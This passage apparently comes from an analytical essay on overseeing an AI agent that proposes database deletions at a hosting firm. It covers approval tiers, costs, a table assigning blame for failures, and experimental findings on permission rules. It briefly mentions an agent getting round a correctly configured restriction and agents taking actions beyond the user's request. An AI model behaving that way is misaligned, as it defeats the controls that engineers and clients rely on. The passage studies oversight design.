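5. A refusal puts the job on hold and goes to a second engineer, who looks for a safer method. The job also goes on hold if nobody answers.
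6. The firm plants 50 known errors a year and uses the results to improve the screen and the sorting rules.

On the earlier cost assumptions, this would cost about $42,000 a year including expected losses, compared with $291,000 for the original checkpoint. The $42,000 excludes the cost of building the sorting and checking software. The firm would expect to lose a client's data about once every five years, instead of seven times a year. Who should answer for each loss would depend on what had gone wrong.

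| Remaining failure | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| A sorting rule lets a dangerous action through without approval | The team at the firm that wrote the rule |
| The agent gets round a correctly configured restriction | The provider |
| The screen describes a live database as unused | The firm if its usage records were wrong, or the provider if its software misreported them |
| The screen shows a clear warning and the engineer approves anyway | The engineer |
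| The engineer rushes because a manager has raised the load to 40 proposals a day | The manager |
| A backup fails when the firm needs it | The infrastructure team |
| A client requests a deletion and names the wrong database | Mainly the client |
| Something happens that no expert could have foreseen | Nobody is at fault, but the firm still owes the client an explanation |

The table covers only fault and explanation, so the firm would still normally compensate the client and then recover what it could from the provider. Baum and colleagues defend the kind of answerability in the last row for an individual who deploys an agent. They argue that the duty to explain comes from having had the chance to take precautions, so it remains even if the person took all the right ones. This reasoning seems at least as strong for a firm, which has more chances to take precautions.

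### Lost catches and shared blame

One objection to the second step is that the engineer sometimes catches a mistake among the 49,000 proposals that no longer need approval. Yan's experiment gives this objection some support. One group of participants chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They answered an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who reviewed every action. But they also blocked a smaller share of the agent's actions that went beyond the user's request, by 20.1 percentage points.

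However, participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the standing rules. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until a prompt appeared. Yan compared whole designs, so he can't isolate the reason for the approvals, but answering fewer prompts evidently didn't make people stricter about the ones that remained.

The hosting firm therefore can't assume that the engineer's detection rate will rise from 30% to 80%. If it does, the engineer would catch slightly more dangerous deletions than before even if the sorting rules missed six of the ten, because 80% of the remaining four is 3.2, while 30% of ten is three. If the rate stays at 30%, the engineer will catch fewer whenever the rules miss any. The firm could use the planted errors to measure the actual rate, and the holding area would make most mistakes recoverable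 in the meantime. Engineers who review less may also lose some of their skill. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that the AI could have done, to keep them in practice.

The other objection is that if the firm, the provider and the engineer share responsibility, each will blame the others and none will be held responsible. Clients need protection from this, and shouldn't have to work out which row of a table applies to them. Tomašev and colleagues would make each party in a chain answer for everything it took on, including work it passed to someone else. The client could then claim the full $40,000 from the hosting firm, subject to any cap in their contract, and leave the firm to pursue the provider.

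Inside the firm, a schedule that divides responsibility among eight people may still leave a failure that none of them is responsible for. One senior person should be responsible for the whole schedule, including anything it leaves out. Baum and colleagues warn that well-documented oversight can still become "theatre", and a schedule that nobody has used in an incident review is a likely example. The schedule can limit the engineer's part to using the three minutes and refusing a deletion when the screen shows a clear warning.
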